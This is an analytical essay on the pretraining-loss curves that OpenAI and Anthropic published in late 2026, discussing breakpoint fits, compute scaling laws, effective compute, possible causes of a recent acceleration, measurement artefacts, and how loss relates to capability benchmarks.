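In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their models over several years. Companies rarely release such figures, and OpenAI had published its earlier forecasts for single runs without the numbers needed to check them. Both records plot loss against date but omit the model size, training tokens and compute for each point, which limits what a forecaster can learn from them about how loss depends on compute, L(C).

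### OpenAI's record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning) trained since GPT-3.5. It scored all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards and judged this more urgent than keeping the figures from competitors.

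GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.876 for GPT-4.5, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. These losses are far below those in the earlier examples, partly because code is more predictable than ordinary web text.

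The decline was uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and OpenAI did not match its loss again until GPT-5.5.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 nats a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

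The factor of seven depends on how the lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as 4 to 10. One reason is that the earlier line averages over two different periods. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a long plateau followed.

Under a compute law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by less each year rather than accelerating downward, because reducible loss shrinks by a constant percentage. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60 (an invented figure), the current loss is 0.90, and the exponent is 0.178, as in the refitted Chinchilla law. If compute grew tenfold each year, loss would fall by 0.10 nats in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.04 in the third. A yearly fall several times larger than before would require much faster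 growth in compute or a change in something other than compute. A steeper slope within one recipe is also possible, but OpenAI did not keep its recipe fixed over these years.

### Anthropic's record

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling laws paper, published Anthropic's curve on December 4, 2026. It runs from Claude 1 to three internal models. The table converts the values listed by 机器之心 into yearly rates.

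| Period | Models compared | Loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 6% |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 9% |
| April to November 2026 | Mythos Preview and the latest internal model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 17% |

The size of the speed-up in 2026 depends partly on the internal models. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, had a loss of 0.237, so released models alone improved only about half as much after Mythos Preview as the series that includes internal models. An internal model enters the record earlier than a released model of the same quality would, so a series that starts with released models and ends with internal ones will look too steep at the end. For example, the internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2, which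 Anthropic released later. METR found a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

The levels of the two curves cannot be compared. Claude 1's loss of 0.313 is less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but Claude 1 was a much weaker model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relays Kaplan's explanation that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes can be compared. Comparing the shapes also requires care because a 10% fall means more on text where most of the loss is irreducible, and neither company has published an estimate of its irreducible loss.

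### Loss by date and loss by compute

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's record but wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that axis, nobody outside the companies can check a compute law against the plotted points. Between generations, a developer may change the compute, the ratio of tokens to parameters, the architecture, the optimizer and the training text. L(C) accounts only for the change in compute. A law fitted to one recipe can therefore predict the loss of a much larger run of that recipe accurately and still be far off for the next generation of models.

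In Anthropic's one disclosure about compute, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) dates the post to December 4, the day Kaplan's article appeared with the same figure. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the total includes training after pretraining, so pretraining alone would have used less.

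The disclosure does not establish how much compute was used for any one point on Anthropic's curve, because "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Still, the disclosure makes it harder to explain Anthropic's progress by larger training runs. Kaplan attributes that progress mainly to better algorithms, and expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

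Anthropic's record also provides slight evidence that a smaller model can have a lower loss than a larger one. Opus 5.5 has a smaller base model than Fable 5.2, and probably than the earlier Fable models as well. Yet its loss of 0.243 is lower than the 0.248 of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released a month earlier. A law fitted to Anthropic's models that predicted loss from size alone would probably have ranked Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in the wrong order.

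Some points may not be separate training runs. Nesov guesses that both companies continue to pretrain existing models and release the results as new versions. In that case, the later versions would be over-trained, and a compute law would forecast too low a loss for them.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough test of whether a single compute law fits OpenAI's models across generations. By the company's naming convention, it had about ten times the scale of GPT-4, and its loss was 0.876 instead of about 0.91. If a power law with no floor fits both models, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies loss by 0.963. Reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would then take 3.7 more tenfold increases, or about 5,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. If the law has a floor of 0.60, it would take about 44,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. Our World in Data's estimate of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version,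 is only about five times what GPT-4.5 would have used.

The figure of 5,000 is very sensitive to small errors in the first two losses. For example, GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. If each new token covers 3% more text and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by more than the raw losses suggest, and the figure drops to about 120. GPT-4.5 may also have been short of suitable data, as its developers indicated. But even 120 is far more than five, so a forecaster who extended the trend from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 would probably have predicted much too high a loss for OpenAI's late-2026 models.

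### Effective compute

Researchers often express a better recipe as a saving in compute. Effective compute is the compute an older recipe would need to match the loss of a newer one. If the older recipe follows L(C) = E + k/C^γ and the newer model has a loss of L_new, then

C_eff = [k/(L_new − E)]^(1/γ).

Dividing C_eff by the compute the newer model actually used gives the efficiency gain, m. In the simplest case m is the same at every scale, and the newer recipe follows

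L(C) = E + k/(mC)^γ.

An efficiency gain that multiplies effective compute by m shifts the loss curve to the left on a logarithmic compute axis, without changing its floor or exponent. A forecaster who knows m can keep the old law and enter mC in place of C. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a tenfold efficiency gain lowers the predicted loss of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from 1.91 to 1.88 nats.

However, m often changes with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture-of-experts design that gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold saving at 10²⁵. Fits by Tian and colleagues at Ant Group implied that the saving also grows with scale in real sparse models. A developer who measured such a saving only on small runs would underestimate it for a large run, and would overestimate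 it for small runs if they measured it only at the frontier.

The conversion from loss to effective compute also depends heavily on the assumed floor. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.90 for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows how much effective compute that fall represents under three assumed floors, with the exponent held at 0.178.

| Assumed floor for OpenAI's code | Growth in effective compute |
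|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 11-fold |
| 0.6 | 34-fold |

The exponent comes from DeepMind's web text and may be wrong for code, so these figures show only the sensitivity. If a new model's loss falls below the floor fitted to an older recipe, effective compute has no finite value. This can happen without any change in the entropy of the test text, because a fitted floor includes any loss that more compute cannot remove under that recipe, such as the loss from training on too little text of the relevant kind. Putting more code into the training mixture could lower the loss on OpenAI's test at every compute budget.

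Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the contributions of data and models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that budget, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

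The two gains were mostly independent. A model that added the effects of data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the 6-fold to 34-fold growth in the table would take roughly three to six years without any increase in actual compute.

But Patel and Han compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because they thought a comparison on one fixed test text would be unfair when the training collections differed. The same difficulty affects OpenAI's record, where the test text stayed fixed while the training data changed.

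Their results may also not carry over to large models. Careful selection of text helps small models more because they have little capacity. A large developer that filtered its text as strictly would have to train on the remaining text many times. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design make very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, but do not save compute in small runs. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP does not measure that benefit.

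Only guesses are available for 2026. Nesov puts the gain from Anthropic's newest pretraining methods at about threefold. To measure the gain directly, a developer would need little more than small and medium training runs with both the old and new recipes, which would show whether the loss curve had shifted, steepened or changed its floor. OpenAI and Anthropic have presumably made such comparisons internally but have not published them.

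### Explanations for the faster fall

AI systems may have sped up the research that lowers the loss. Two weeks before OpenAI published its record, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra relied on a METR study of Anthropic that was about capabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about loss.

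According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an avalanche as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to them. This forecast does not establish that AI caused the break in February 2026.

The evidence from capabilities is disputed as well. In a later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, nostalgebraist (2024) observed that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic began later. If so, help from AI researchers isn't needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the fall in pretraining loss, though, because companies measure that loss before reinforcement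 learning begins.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, proposes a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's curve. For two years OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the product of two years of research. Once OpenAI had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply all those improvements together and also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and the GPT-6.2 Astra base model leave enough time for another large run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw considers this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

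The published losses fit this account quite well. Spud's date coincides with METR's breakpoint, and OpenAI's loss plateaued and then dropped steeply, as it would if scaling had been delayed. Some of the drop only brought OpenAI back to the level GPT-4.5 had reached a year earlier. Anthropic's loss had no comparable plateau, and its acceleration was weaker. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, one might expect both curves to bend by similar amounts, unless OpenAI gained far more from it than Anthropic did. Both explanations could be true, since some of the accumulated research may have involved AI.

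The two explanations also lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI has been drawing on a backlog of stored improvements and spare capacity, then once that runs out, the fall in loss should slow towards the rate at which it finds new improvements and buys new chips. The steep rate could continue or increase if AI-assisted research is the cause. A few more model generations would help to tell the two explanations apart, but extending the line of 0.156 nats a year assumes that the fall won't slow.

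The steepening could also be partly a measurement artefact. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, raised this concern, which Mowshowitz doubts but accepts is possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses similarly and mostly doesn't affect the comparison. A small sample is a bigger problem if it overrepresents one style of code, because a change in the training mixture that suits that style would then look like general progress.

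The tokenizer is another possible source of error. With a larger vocabulary, each token usually covers more text and is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, the switch to a larger vocabulary at GPT-4o would have hidden some of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4, making the plateau look too flat and the later acceleration too large. Tokenizer differences could explain the drop in 2026 only if OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

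Ord's other objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code exaggerates their improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The three measurements agreed closely, which makes Ord's objection less likely to be serious. However, OpenAI may have changed its training mixture more than the developers of those models did, and the only test text in its record is its own code.

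Developers can also change the measured loss without changing the finished product much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining and adding extra training objectives. Kaplan raised these as ways to evade a limit on loss, but the same changes made without that intent would distort a comparison between generations just as much.

### Loss and capability

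Even a correct forecast of loss would leave much of a model's capability unpredicted. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

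GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in the 19 downloadable models by predicting each one's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came without any change in pretraining loss. Loss was still informative, since loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores.

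The opposite mismatch appears in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index had a matching break. In a note of December 5, which Techkoll describes, METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely moves, as happened with o1 and o3. METR hypothesizes that this progress slowed just as the base models began to improve faster, which could have kept the capability trend smooth.
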